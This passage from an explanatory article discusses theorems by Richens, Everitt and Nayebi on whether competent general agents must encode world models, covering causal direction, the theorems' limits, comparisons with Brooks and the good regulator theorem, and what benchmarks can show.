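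The same method can reveal which way causation runs. Suppose that ice triggers a dashboard warning, and 90% of roads are icy when the warning is on. If someone forces the warning on, half of the roads are still icy, so the best decision changes at q = 0.5 as before. A driver who thought the warning caused ice would keep fitting chains until q reached 0.72.

Adapting to shifts in the environment requires more knowledge than achieving goals in a fixed one. Richens and colleagues consider two variables in the same state, one of which immediately affects the other. The transition probabilities usually fit a causal link in either direction, and an agent can plan perfectly without knowing which is right. But if a shift directly changes only one of the variables, the agent needs to know the direction of the link.

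The causal theorems apply only if the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. They therefore cover predicting a skid but not braking to prevent one. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proofs. A more serious limit is that the agent must be robust to shifts in every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer shifts would still reveal part of the causal graph.

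### A policy can encode a model without using it

All these theorems concern the information in an agent's choices. If a tester can calculate transition probabilities from those choices, the choices must contain that information, but the agent might not use a model to make them. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that an agent plans with its model. An agent that looked up the right beep for every lift goal in an enormous table would also satisfy the theorem.

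They nevertheless conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. They contrast this with Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations because the world is its own best model. The theorem rules out an agent that succeeds across the whole family of goals while its choices carry no information about the probabilities. It does not refute all of Brooks's view, since an agent's policy could encode the probabilities without representing them explicitly.

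The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), an older result often cited as proof that a good controller must have a model of the system it controls, faced a more damaging objection. Wentworth pointed out in 2021 that the "model" in the theorem can be trivial, and that a controller that always does the same thing might qualify. Richens and colleagues avoid this problem because their extracted model has to predict where each action leads. Nayebi avoids it by requiring each answer to be clearly right for a fair share of the bets, so an agent that always gives the same answer has high regret.

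Richens and colleagues say that looking for world models by editing activations risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds consistently to an edited model must already have a causal model. This would be a problem if researchers assumed that the response was consistent. But in the Othello experiment, Li and colleagues measured the response, which could have been inconsistent.

### Which successes count

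Few benchmarks include goals like those about the lift. AutumnBench has three tasks for each world, and even an agent that solved all three would satisfy only a small part of the theorem's assumptions. Success at a few tasks may require only a model that is value equivalent for those tasks. More generally, Nayebi points out that the theorems do not imply that an agent must distinguish states its goals never test. The theorems are therefore compatible with the finding that agents in ALFWorld got better at household tasks while their predictions got worse.

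The proof by Richens and colleagues uses only part of the family of goals. For each transition, it needs about as many goals as there are attempts, though an efficient search needs fewer. A world with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions. With 200 attempts each, an efficient search would test the agent on about 16,000 goals to cover them all. An agent with a narrower range of skills may have only a partial model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) aims to make an agent's search more efficient by using language models as partial models of this sort.

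Showing that an agent meets the theorem's standard of competence is also hard. The failure rate compares the agent with the best possible policy, and a tester needs the lift's true probability to calculate that policy's success rate at the lift goals. If nobody knows the true probability, the extraction still produces an estimate, but it may only reflect the agent's mistaken model. Richens and colleagues offer a version of the theorem for this case. It recovers the model that an agent acts on, accurate or not, provided that the agent's choices are close to optimal according to that model.

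Failure at these goals is weaker evidence than success, because an agent with an accurate model might still plan badly or misinterpret the goal. Richens and colleagues accept that in such cases a probe of the agent's activations could find knowledge that their method would miss.
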